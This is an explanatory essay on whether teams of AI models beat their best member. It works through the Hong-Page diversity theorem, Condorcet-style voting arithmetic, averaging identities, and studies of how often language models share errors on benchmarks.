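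- In the ability group, no member ever makes a solution worse. For some solutions, all members know the way to the optimum. For each of the rest, exactly one member can make an improvement, and these openings are spread fairly evenly over the group.
- In the diversity group, members have many different ways to improve almost every solution. But there is one solution, x⁰, that one member makes worse.

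The ability group then reaches the optimum with probability 1, because some member can always improve the solution and will eventually get a turn. The diversity group has some chance of going back and forth at x⁰ and stopping there, so its average is below 1.

Disagreement and harmful members are more realistic than guaranteed unanimity. A language model that reviews a correct draft can replace it with a wrong one. However, only the diversity group has such a member, even though a group with high average ability would make mistakes too. The ability group could also get stuck if one of its members made the same error at x⁰ and the only member able to repair it changed the solution back to x⁰.

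The ability group also keeps much of what Hong and Page call diversity, since some member can always improve on a solution short of the optimum. So the theorem compares a team that has no harmful member with one that does. It also sets no minimum for the gap between their average results. If the group gets stuck in one search out of 1,000 and loses 0.25 each time it does, its average falls by only 0.00025. Romaniega doesn't claim that the result describes real groups, but offers it to show how far the choice of assumptions decides the winner, which it does show for both theorems.

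### Checking the assumptions against AI models

To apply Hong and Page's theorem to AI, one can treat a draft answer as a solution and a model that revises it as a solver. This description fits a system in which models revise one another's work, but not a vote among models that never see each other's answers.

The theorem assumes that all team members rank drafts in the same way, and correctly. Software can sometimes do the ranking for them. If a program has to pass a fixed set of tests, the team can keep whichever version passes more of them, and a proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid. For most other work, the models have to judge the drafts themselves, including in safety classification, where the task is to decide which label is better.

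The theorem also fails to apply to safe-or-unsafe verdicts for a more basic reason. *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (2015) shows that no set of solvers can satisfy its assumptions when there are only two options. The diversity assumption requires some solver to move from the wrong option to the only other one, which is right. That solver then reaches the right option from both starting points, which contradicts the assumption that no solver always succeeds. The theorem therefore doesn't support a panel that labels replies one at a time, whichever models it includes. One could treat 100 replies as a single problem with 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of labels, but the models would then have to recognise which of two sets contains fewer errors.

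The theorem assumes that some member of the team can always improve on a wrong answer. This assumption fails if every model sticks to the same wrong answer on even one question. In the chatbot example, all three models mislabelled four replies. If they kept those labels after seeing each other's reasons, the team could not correct them.

Thompson's problem with ties returns with multiple-choice questions. On a question with four options, marked right or wrong, the three wrong options all have the same value. One model may change B to C and another may change C to B, so some model always changes the answer, but none reaches the right one, D. Under the repaired assumption, each wrong answer the team could start from would need at least one model that corrects it.

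Romaniega offers a quick way to test all the assumptions together. If they held, a large enough random group would always find the optimum, and its members would agree on it unanimously. So any AI team that ever ends up wrong or divided either breaks at least one assumption or is too small. Such a team isn't necessarily worse than its best member. Hong and Page's simulated agents also broke the diversity assumption, and their random groups still won. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that such a team gains anything, so the only way to find out is to measure its performance.

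**Are copies useless?** In the theorem, copies of a solver always behave identically, and this is where AI models differ most from the solvers in the proof. Cloning, which made the theorem absurd for job applicants, is easy for AI, because a company can run the same model as often as it likes. But two runs of one model can differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. A single-model team is therefore not the group of identical solvers that Hong and Page's random group defeats. The runs come close to being identical only if a developer turns the random choice off.

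Suppose a model faces 100 programming problems, and tests reliably show whether a program works. On 50 of the problems, each run has an independent 30% chance of success, and the model never solves the other 50. Its expected score after one run is 15.

| Runs of the model | Expected problems solved | Added by the last run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 25.5 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 32.9 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 48.6 | 0.6 |

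Under the theorem's assumptions, every number after the first in the last column should be zero. Suppose a much weaker model solves none of the problems in the first half and 5% of those in the second. Adding it to the team adds 2.5 solved problems, far fewer than a second run of the strong model adds but about four times as many as a tenth run does. The theorem's reasoning becomes relevant once repeated runs have solved most of the problems that one model can solve, so comparing a mixed team with a single run of its best member doesn't show the effect.

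The example also depends on the tests, because without them the team would have to find the one working program among several failures, and extra runs would help less.

In the theorem, solvers are drawn with repeats allowed, so copies of the best solver, φ*, fill the group of the best. People who build AI teams usually pick from a list on which each model appears once, so their top three are three different models. Romaniega notes that without repeats the theorem can fail, since the best group may contain the same solvers that make the random group succeed. This is more likely when several leading models have almost the same score. Small differences in the test questions may then decide which one comes first, and two of them may complement each other, as the tied solvers did in Romaniega's example.

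Models that aren't copies of each other can still be alike, because developers train them on much of the same text, and some train new models on the output of older ones. Researchers would have to measure whether the leading models get stuck on the same questions. Hong and Page's argument would apply to AI to the extent that they do and that some less able model can get past those questions.

**Is the pool large and competent?** The theorem may need a pool far larger than the number of different solvers in it. Public collections of AI models are enormous, but many entries are small models or adapted versions of others, and perhaps only a few dozen are serious candidates for a difficult task. Random draws from a whole collection would mostly produce weak teams. Page's advice to employers, which Thompson quotes, applies only "provided the people are all smart". If the builder keeps only the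 strong models, the pool shrinks, and Page expects the best members of a small pool to be varied enough to win.

A random team is rarely the realistic alternative to a team of the best models. A builder who already has the two best models might have to choose between the third best and a weaker one that fails on different questions. The mixed groups that Grim and colleagues studied are the closest match to this choice, and their success gives some reason to consider the weaker model. Whether it helps depends on how often it is right when the other two are wrong, and on whether the team's method of combining answers can use those correct answers.

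## The arithmetic of votes and averages

When three models vote on a yes-or-no question, a model that alone has the right answer is always outvoted. Hong and Page's theorem assumes that any one member can correct the group, so it can't predict the outcome of such a vote. Older results can, and they are less favorable to including weak members.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet asked how often a jury's majority reaches the right verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out his answer in modern form. A group takes a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct, under two conditions:

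- Independence: whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is.
- Competence: every voter has the same probability p of being right, and p is above one half.

The majority's chance of being right then rises as the group grows (counting odd sizes only, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

If three voters are each right independently with probability p, their majority is right when all three or exactly two are right, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). With p = 0.8 this is 0.512 + 0.384, or 89.6%. Five such voters reach 94.2%, and 13 exceed 99%, as Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983) point out in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*. When p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. Three voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35.2% of the time, and larger groups do worse.

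If AI models met both conditions, a dozen mediocre ones would be nearly infallible as a group, but they meet neither exactly. Someone building a team mostly needs to know whether it beats its best member. The assumption of equal accuracy obscures that comparison because it makes every member tie for best.

### When three voters beat the best of them

Suppose the voters are still independent, but the best member is right with probability a and its two partners with probabilities b and c. The vote departs from the best member's answer only when both partners oppose it. This helps if the best member is wrong and both partners are right, and hurts if the best member is right and both partners are wrong. The gain over the best member is therefore

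(1 − a) · b · c − a · (1 − b) · (1 − c).

Dividing by (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c) shows that the gain is positive exactly when

b/(1 − b) × c/(1 − c) > a/(1 − a).

Each fraction is a voter's odds of being right, so a 90% voter has odds of 9. The vote wins if the partners' odds, multiplied together, exceed the best member's. With a best member at 90%:

| Accuracy of each partner | Product of the partners' odds | Vote corrects the best member | Vote wrongly overrules it | Vote's accuracy |
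|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5.4 | 4.9% | 8.1% | 86.8% |
| 75% | 9 | 5.6% | 5.6% | 90.0% |
| 80% | 16 | 6.4% | 3.6% | 92.8% |

The partners can be much less accurate than the best member, but the accuracy they need rises with its accuracy. If the best member is right 98% of the time, its odds of being right are 49 to 1, and two equally accurate partners must each be right more than 87.5% of the time for the team to beat it.

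Enough weaker models can make a majority vote more accurate than the best model alone, as long as the voters are independent. When a model with 90% accuracy votes with two models with 70% accuracy, the majority is right 86.8% of the time. With four of the weaker models, this rises to 89.0%. It takes six to beat the best model, at 91.1%.

It is much easier for a team to beat its average member than its best one. *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members* (Feld and Grofman, 1984) proves that if independent voters are each right at least half the time, their majority is at least as accurate as their average. It also shows that making the accuracies more unequal, while keeping the average fixed, can't lower the majority's accuracy. Three voters at 80% reach 89.6% by majority vote, which is 9.6 points above their best member. Voters at 95%, 80% and 65% have the same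 average and reach about 91%, but that is 4 points below their best member.

Adding a voter who is more accurate than the group's average can also make the majority vote less accurate. In an example from Feld and Grofman, two voters are always right and a third guesses, so the majority is always right. Adding a fourth voter who is right 90% of the time, above the group's average of 83%, lowers the majority's accuracy to 97.5% if a coin toss settles ties. A new voter is certain to help only if it is more accurate than the existing group's majority vote (again assuming that nobody is below one half).

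### Weighting the votes

The two 70% models can outvote the 90% model because all three votes count equally. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) gives the best possible rule for independent voters when both options are equally likely in advance. The rule weights each vote by log(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds that the voter is right, where p is the voter's accuracy. Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds that an answer is right, and logarithms turn that multiplication into a sum of weights.

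When each vote is weighted by the natural logarithm of the voter's odds of being right, a 90% voter has a weight of 2.20 and a 70% voter has 0.85. If the best member is right 90% of the time, two 70% partners have a combined weight of 1.69, too little to overrule it, so the team also scores 90%. Two 80% partners have a combined weight of 2.77 and can overrule it, so the weighted vote is the same as an ordinary majority. The three-voter condition therefore tests whether the partners are more likely to be right than the best member when they both disagree with it.

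Weighting the votes can also let a larger team beat its best member. Shapley and Grofman consider two voters who are each right 90% of the time and three who are each right 60% of the time. The best member alone scores 90% and a simple majority 87.7%, but the weighted vote scores 92.7%. The two strong voters decide the outcome when they agree, and the three weak ones break the tie when they don't.

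A vote with the correct weights does at least as well on average as the best member, because one option is to give that member all the weight. But to set the weights, the builder has to know how accurate each model is. Grofman and colleagues suggest estimating this without an answer key, by counting how often each voter agrees with the majority. That would suit a company with thousands of unlabelled chatbot replies, but it is risky if the models share mistakes, because a model that makes the common mistake then gets a higher weight than one that avoids it.

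### When members err together

Voters who never communicate can still make the same mistakes. Common causes such as shared evidence or shared concepts are enough to correlate their votes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Language models are an obvious case because they learn from much of the same text.

The three chatbot judges from the earlier example show how correlated errors can lower a vote's score. B's odds of being right are 5.25 and C's are 2.70, and their product, 14.2, is well above A's 6.1. If the errors were independent, B and C would together correct A on about 8.6 of the 100 replies and wrongly overrule it on 3.7, for a score of 90.9. They actually corrected A on only three replies and wrongly overruled it on four. The vote scored 85 because B and C tended to fail on the replies that A also got wrong.

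The problem is easier to see in repeated runs of one model. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions many times, and its runs are independent on any given question. It is right in 95% of runs on 80 of the questions, but in only 20% of runs on the other 20. Its average accuracy is 80%, and at that accuracy Condorcet's formula predicts that a majority of 13 votes will be right more than 99% of the time. The actual majority is right 81.5% of the time with three runs and 80.1% with 13, and its accuracy approaches 80% as more runs are added. Adding runs makes the model's most common answer more likely to win, and on 20 questions that answer is wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič prove that, in general, a plurality vote over many runs converges to the model's most common answer. They add that the runs are correlated because some questions are harder than others, without any run influencing another.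 The correlation in this example is 0.56.

### The effective number of members

A standard formula converts correlation into a number of members. Suppose N members each estimate a quantity, each error has variance σ², and each pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the average is the sum of N variances, σ² each, and N(N − 1) covariances, ρσ² each, all divided by N². This simplifies to

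(σ²/N) · [1 + (N − 1)ρ],

an expression that *AgenticRS-EnsNAS* (2026) also uses in a method for designing ensembles automatically. An average of n independent members would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of members:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Fortuna and Bertalanič credit the formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling. As N grows, the result approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it.

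| Members | Effective number at ρ = 0.4 | Effective number at ρ = 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.43 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 1.92 | 1.34 |
| 10 | 2.17 | 1.40 |
| 40 | 2.41 | 1.45 |
| Ceiling | 2.50 | 1.47 |

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured correlations close to these, the lower one between different models and the higher one between runs of the same model. At those values, two different models reduce random error slightly more than ten runs of one model do. In either case, adding members after the first few helps very little.

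The formula covers only random error. If all the members overestimate a quantity by 20%, so does their average, however many there are. Fortuna and Bertalanič therefore write a team's expected squared error as b² + σ²/n, where b is the error the members share and n is the effective number of members. Increasing n shrinks only the second term.

The formula is also a rough guide to votes, because a vote depends on whether more than half the members are wrong on the same question. Begin and colleagues, who apply it to AI agents betting in a simulated market, call it a proxy and say they have not derived it from how the market sets prices. The formula also does not account for how accurate the members are. Ten models with independent errors count as ten even if each is right only 40% of the time and voting makes them worse.

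### An exact count for three models

For three models, simple counting gives the exact answer. Let B be the best member's accuracy, D the share of questions that a pair of models both miss, averaged over the three pairs, and F the share that all three miss. Kim states the identity

gain = 1 − B − 3D + 2F.

The vote fails when at least two of the three models are wrong. The three pairs' shared error rates add up to 3D. This sum counts a question once if exactly two models miss it and three times if all three do. Subtracting 2F removes the extra counts, so the vote's error rate is 3D − 2F. The best member's error rate is 1 − B, so the gain from voting is (1 − B) − (3D − 2F).

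In the chatbot example, A and B both mislabel 8 replies, A and C both mislabel 7, and B and C both mislabel 8, so 3D is 23%. All three mislabel 4 replies. The gain is 100 − 86 − 23 + 8, or −1 point, as before, and calculating it doesn't require assuming independence.

The identity shows why pairwise measures of diversity can mislead. Suppose the three accuracies and the three pairs' shared misses stay as they are, and only the overlap of all three changes:

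| Replies that all three mislabel | Replies that exactly two mislabel | Vote's score | Gain over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 79 | −7 |
| 4 | 11 | 85 | −1 |
| 7 | 2 | 91 | +5 |

Every row has the same average error correlation, about 0.30, and the same effective number, about 1.9, yet the votes differ by 12 points. The vote does better in rows with more replies that all three models get wrong, because two wrong models are enough to lose a reply and a third mistake does no further harm. For a fixed number of paired mistakes, the vote does better when they are concentrated on a few replies than when they are scattered over many.

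Someone choosing models should therefore count how often at least two of them get the same question wrong, and compare that with the best member's error rate. Kim found that fewer than one in ten three-model votes beat their best member on any of three benchmarks.

### Averages of numerical estimates

Averages obey a different rule, which Hong and Page call the diversity prediction theorem. Let the true value be θ, the members' estimates s₁ to s_N, and their mean c. Each member's error splits into two parts:

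s_i − θ = (s_i − c) + (c − θ).

Squaring this gives (s_i − c)² + (c − θ)² + 2(s_i − c)(c − θ). The last term disappears when averaged over the members, because the distances from a mean always sum to zero. What remains, after rearranging, is

(c − θ)² = average of (s_i − θ)² − average of (s_i − c)².

The group's squared error equals the average member's squared error minus the spread of the estimates. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves the same for weighted averages. Because the spread can't be negative, the group is never worse than its average member by this measure, and it is better whenever two members disagree. This holds on every question, even if the members are inaccurate or their errors are correlated. A majority vote, however, can do worse than its average member. Three models could each be right on 60 of 100 questions and their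 vote on only 40, if exactly two of them failed on each of the other 60.

The guarantee doesn't extend to the best member. In the following cases the true value is 100:

| Estimates | Mean | Average squared error | Spread | Group's squared error | Best member's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88, 106, 112 | 102 | 108 | 104 | 4 | 36 |
| 103, 109, 121 | 111 | 177 | 56 | 121 | 9 |
| 103, 109, 151 | 121 | 897 | 456 | 441 | 9 |

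The group beats its average member in all three rows, but it beats its best member only in the first, where the estimates fall on both sides of the truth and the errors partly cancel. If all the estimates are too high, their mean is further from the truth than the closest estimate. The identity implies that the group beats its best member only if the spread is larger than the gap between the average squared error and the best member's. In the second row that gap is 168 and the spread is 56.

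The third row also shows that spread isn't valuable in itself. Moving one estimate from 121 to 151 increases the spread eightfold but raises the average error by even more, so the group does worse. The identity allows a group to have both a large error and a large spread, so Romaniega criticises a lecture in which Page attributed large collective errors to a lack of diversity. Page is more careful in a later book, *The Diversity Bonus*, which Romaniega also quotes. He advises against picking either the three most accurate people or the three most diverse, and recommends comparing whole groups on average error and spread together.

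The same arithmetic covers probability forecasts if the outcome counts as 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to explain why some AI forecasters add more to a team than their own scores suggest. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) extends the identity to other measures of error, each with its own way of averaging.

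An event's outcome counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, so probability forecasts can't fall on both sides of it. The average forecast therefore can't beat the closest one on any single question, but it can beat the best model over many questions. Suppose two events both happen, and one model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 while another gives 0.5 and 0.9. Each model has a mean squared error of 0.13. Their average forecast is 0.7 for both events, which gives an error of 0.09. The average does better because each model's large error was on a different event.

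## How far AI models make the same mistakes

How much a team gains from voting or averaging depends on how often its members get the same questions wrong. Researchers can measure this for language models because some public leaderboards, which rank models by test score, publish each model's answer to every question. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses two of these leaderboards. The one on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, supplied 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, supplied 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions.

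When two models both get a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong option. On HELM, where questions have four options, pairs of models did so 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance. Nearly every pair on both leaderboards matched more often than chance would predict.

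Models sold under different brand names may be the same model. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, both got about 22% of the HELM questions wrong and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two.

The 60% figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It is not an error correlation, because it leaves out how often both are wrong on the same question. The figure matters for votes with more than two options. If two of three models are wrong and choose the same option, the wrong answer wins, but if they choose different options, no option has a majority. On safe-or-unsafe questions, two wrong models always agree, so only the number of shared failures matters.

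### Which models are most alike

Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair of models adds to the pair's agreement on wrong answers, holding the other features fixed. The table gives these estimates in percentage points.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | not tested |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.6 |

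On HELM, how often two models agree on wrong answers is linked far more strongly to their accuracy than to whether they come from the same company. Two strong models from rival companies should therefore share more errors than two average models from the same company. But a regression can't show that making a model more accurate causes its errors to resemble those of other models, and Kim and colleagues concede that their measure doesn't account for how hard each question is.

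In one study, 20 models rated how well resumes fit job descriptions. The errors of different models, measured against human ratings, had a correlation of about 0.65, which was not clearly different for models from the same company. In a simulated job market, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms' rankings had been independent. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so shared errors may not explain the whole difference.

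### Copies and different families

Begin and colleagues compared copies of one model with different models, using small models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM). The models chose between a true and a false answer to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. The correlation was 0.68 between runs of one model and 0.40 between families. At those levels, ten copies of one model are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten models from different families are worth about 2.2. The second figure is an extrapolation, since the experiment had only four families.

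Begin and colleagues let ten copies of Llama bet against one another in a simulated prediction market. The copies took turns over three rounds. Each saw the current price of both answers and bought the one it favored if its confidence in that answer was higher than the price. The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy working alone. The market's figure has a margin of error of 5.2 points either way, so the gap doesn't show that the market did worse. In a separate test, markets of 5 to 40 copies scored between 66.0% and 69.6%, with no upward trend. Adding copies evidently didn't help, but these figures don't show how a market of different models would do.

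Lowering the correlation between runs can also lower accuracy. When Begin and colleagues set the randomness of Llama's word choice high, the correlation between its runs fell to 0.21, but its accuracy fell to 61.9%. Giving the ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44, almost as low as between model families, without reducing accuracy.

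Larger models also tend to fail on the same tasks. *The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) tested five chatbots current in October 2025 on 500 everyday calculation tasks. Correlations between pairs of chatbots in which tasks they got right ranged from 0.38 to 0.65. The highest was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, which were made by companies on different continents. Herambourg and colleagues regard the partial overlap as promising for teams of models, but they didn't test any teams.

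*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and contrasts it with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. Forecasting errors also correlate partly because nobody can foresee the outcome. Two forecasters who give every coin toss a 50% chance of heads will make the same error on every toss, however differently they reason.

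### What preference training changes

Begin and colleagues trace part of the correlation between copies to preference training, a late stage of training. Developers first train a model to predict text, then fine-tune it on example answers. In preference training, they show it pairs of answers and adjust it to make the preferred one more likely. Some research groups publish versions of a model from before and after this stage, so the two can be compared directly.

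| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Princeton's Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The Princeton model shows the largest rise in error correlation but is the weakest evidence. Before preference training it was barely better than chance, and errors from guessing hardly correlate. The two Tulu models are more convincing, because they started well above chance and their correlations still rose by 0.24 and 0.28.

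In each row, the correlation is between runs of a single model. The test therefore shows that preference training makes a model more likely to repeat the same mistakes from run to run. It doesn't show that the training makes different companies' models more alike, which would matter for a mixed team. That could happen if the companies trained on similar preferences, but testing it would require measuring the correlation between two different models before and after preference training. If the training makes only a model's own runs more alike, it strengthens the case for mixing models, because extra runs of one model become less useful.

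### Estimating similarity without an answer key

A company choosing models for a new task often has no correct answers to check them against, so it can't count the errors they share. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, by Ross Tieman and Evan Markou, proposes estimating similarity from the models' answers to unrelated open-ended prompts. The method uses a file-compression program, which shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns. If two models write in similar patterns, their responses compress better together than separately. Length and character mix also affect the result, so Tieman and Markou repeat the calculation with the characters of each response shuffled and keep only the difference that the shuffled text doesn't account for.

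Tieman and Markou applied this to 38 models from 20 providers and then tested the same models on ten benchmarks. Pairs of models that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers on every benchmark, after adjustment for accuracy and for differences in what the responses meant. The average rank correlation was weak, at −0.216, and fell by about half when stronger software measured the differences in meaning. Tieman and Markou suspect that it is weak partly because today's models are so similar.

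The measure still helped to pick teams. Out of all 501,942 possible teams of five, Tieman and Markou took the 200 most diverse by this measure. By majority vote, these teams gave 72.4 correct and 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 71.6 correct and 12.7 wrong for other teams with equally accurate members. A builder who has already decided to use a team can therefore choose a better one, but the results don't show that the team would beat its best member.

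### An argument from prices

*The AI Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Roth, 2026) applies an economic argument to shared errors. If a combination of cheap models clearly outperformed the best single model at the same price, anyone could resell the combination at a profit. Economists call this arbitrage and expect competition to remove most of it. Roth assumes the same holds for AI models and derives what that implies about their errors.

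Suppose three cheap models each cost one cent per question and answer 90 out of 100 questions correctly, while the best single model at three cents answers 92 correctly. There is no arbitrage only if no way of combining the three cheap models scores above 92.

| Way of combining | Score if errors were independent | What a score of 92 or less requires |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 97.2 | at least two models fail together on 8 or more questions |
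| Picking the right answer with a perfect checker | 99.9 | all three models fail together on 8 or more questions |

The second requirement is strict, because at least eight of each model's ten mistakes must fall on questions that all three models get wrong. Roth calls such a set of questions a shared hard core. Routing leads to a different requirement, which is that without arbitrage, no cheap model can be much better than the others at any common, easily recognised kind of question.

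Roth checked these predictions on quarterly snapshots of commercial models answering MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The possible gains from combining models were small, most errors fell on a small number of questions, and the models showed little specialisation.

The argument explains why models that share neither training data nor design might still fail together, but the causation could also run the other way. If every model gets some of the same questions wrong for an unrelated reason, combinations will fail to beat single models even if no reseller looks for a bargain. So the snapshots fit the hypothesis but don't show that competition causes the shared errors.

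Evidence from individual tasks is mixed. On 3,076 medical questions, *From Small to Large* (2026) reports 88.0% for a vote of 12 models and 88.3% for the best single model. Even the best possible team, picked in hindsight, reached only 89.4%, so there was little to gain from combining models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the errors don't form a shared hard core in Roth's strict sense. A reliable way to check answers could therefore improve the results considerably, but one is rarely available for legal questions.

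*Computational Arbitrage in AI Model Markets* describes a reseller who divides a customer's budget between two cheap models, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek v3.2, to fix reported software bugs, and finds that the reseller can make a profit. This is a direct counterexample to the strongest form of the hypothesis that AI models make the same mistakes, though it comes from programming, where combining models should be easiest.

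### Similar models or hard questions?

Hong and Page expected the best solvers in a large pool to become alike, and a weaker but different solver to make progress where they get stuck. The finding that more accurate models share more errors fits the first half of this prediction. But different models would also fail together if some questions were harder than others, as would repeated runs of one model.

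*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) tests this explanation on HELM and Hugging Face, the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used. It applies item response theory, a method from educational testing that predicts each answer from the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. Models appear strongly correlated beyond what their abilities predict when the analysis treats all questions as equally difficult, but most of that excess disappears when it allows difficulty to vary. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, reports the same pattern on 27,842 questions, where adjusting for difficulty turned a median agreement score of 0.498 into a correlation of −0.018. In a newer panel of ten models, a small positive dependence of 0.068 remained between model families.

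One weakness of the adjustment is that it estimates difficulty from the models' own results. If every model learned the same false belief from the web, they would all fail a question about it, and the analysis would classify that question as hard even if human experts would find it easy. So a correlation near zero after adjustment can't rule out shared training as the cause of the shared failures. The adjustment also doesn't reduce the damage those failures do to a vote.

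If the usual form of item response theory describes AI models well, it counts against the second half of Hong and Page's prediction. In that form, a more able test-taker has a better chance on every question. A weaker model would therefore have no questions on which it is reliably better than a stronger one, so it couldn't help in the way their theorem requires. It could still improve a vote by helping to outvote a strong model when that model makes an occasional mistake.

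Wrong answer keys can make better models seem to share more errors even if they have no flaw in common. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of four-option questions, and the models' real mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. Two models that each know the true answer 60% of the time would give the same answer on 36% of the questions where both are marked wrong, close to the chance rate. Two models that each know it 95% of the time would match on 89% of such questions, because on most of them both would have given the true answer.

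*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports a manual check of models' errors on 14 popular benchmarks. Flawed questions accounted for at least 75% of the errors on eight of them and less than 25% on five others. According to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), newer benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, also inherit mistakes from older ones. Automatic graders add further errors. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes graders that reject a correct answer because its mathematical form differs from that of the reference solution.

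Some of the shared failures on the ORCA benchmark may have a similar cause. In one task, models must estimate the adult weight of a six-week-old puppy that weighs 3 kg. The expected answer is the puppy's weight divided by its age in weeks, times 52, so a model that uses another rule of thumb fails. Rounding and precision account for another 35% of all ORCA errors.

Chen found that 15 leading models all missed the same questions about 3% of the time, far more than the correlations between pairs of models would predict, even with only one model per provider. On MMLU-Pro, that 3% was six questions out of 200, so a few flawed questions could make a real difference to the result.

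Wrong answer keys can't fully explain why models make the same mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines 15 small models that made rough numerical estimates. Their average errors on each question correlated at 0.83, or between 0.60 and 0.69 after corrections for extreme values and the size of the quantity. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' average error by only about 5%. Errors were not clearly more alike among models from the same family, which suggests the cause lies in the questions or in knowledge all the models share.

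Models probably make the same mistakes on the large leaderboards mostly because some questions are hard, though faulty questions probably explain a growing share of the overlap as scores approach 100%. Hong and Page's prediction remains largely untested. A weaker model that succeeds where the leaders fail may have guessed correctly or matched an error in the answer key. A fair test would use questions with carefully checked answers that the leading models miss on repeated runs, and measure whether a weaker model gets them right just as consistently.

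## Experiments with voting and averaging

Leading models share many of their mistakes, but a team's vote could still beat its best member by correcting the mistakes they don't share. Kim measured how often this happens by checking every team of three within each of three pools of models. The models answered questions from MMLU-Pro, TruthfulQA and MuSiQue, a test that requires combining facts from several supplied passages and writing a short answer.

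| | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in the pool | 30 | 22 | 20 |
| Questions | 453 | 400 | 578 |
| Teams of three | 4,060 | 1,540 | 1,140 |
| Teams that beat the best member in hindsight | 9.95% | 4.68% | 0.61% |
| Teams that beat the best member chosen in advance | 16.15% | 12.81% | 3.42% |
| Average gain over the best member in hindsight | −3.7 points | −2.7 points | −7.1 points |

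In every one of these teams, another member correctly answered at least one question that the best member missed. The vote corrected such a mistake only when both of the other members were right. Depending on the test, the other two were wrong and outvoted a correct best member 2.7 to 3.9 times as often as they corrected a wrong one. None of the 39,565 possible teams of four beat its best member. They did worse than the teams of three because Kim counts a 2–2 split as an error.

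Choosing the best member in advance favors the team in the comparison, partly because the chosen model may not be the strongest on the new questions. Each comparison also uses only half as many questions, so luck affects the result more. Even then, at least five in six teams did not beat the chosen model.

These rates cover all possible teams, including many that nobody would use in practice. Kim accepted models with accuracies from 40% to 92% into the MMLU-Pro pool, so a strong model often shared a team with two much weaker ones. Chen found the same problem in a pool of 15 models. Across all 455 teams of three, the vote averaged 10 points below the best member on MMLU-Pro, but only 2 points below on an easier mix of tests, where the models' scores were closer together.

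### Diversity scores that reward weak models

A builder might try to find the few winning teams by looking for models with a high diversity score. Kim tested five such scores. The simplest, called strict diversity, is the share of questions on which two models are not both right. It equals

2 × (1 − average accuracy) − share of questions that both miss.

The first term is usually the larger one, so the score rises mainly because the models are less accurate. In the chatbot example, A and C have a strict diversity of 34%, while A and B have 22%, mostly because C makes 27 mistakes and B makes 16. Ranking Kim's teams by strict diversity gave almost the same order as ranking them from least to most accurate, with correlations between 0.97 and 0.99. Teams with higher scores therefore tended to gain less from voting.

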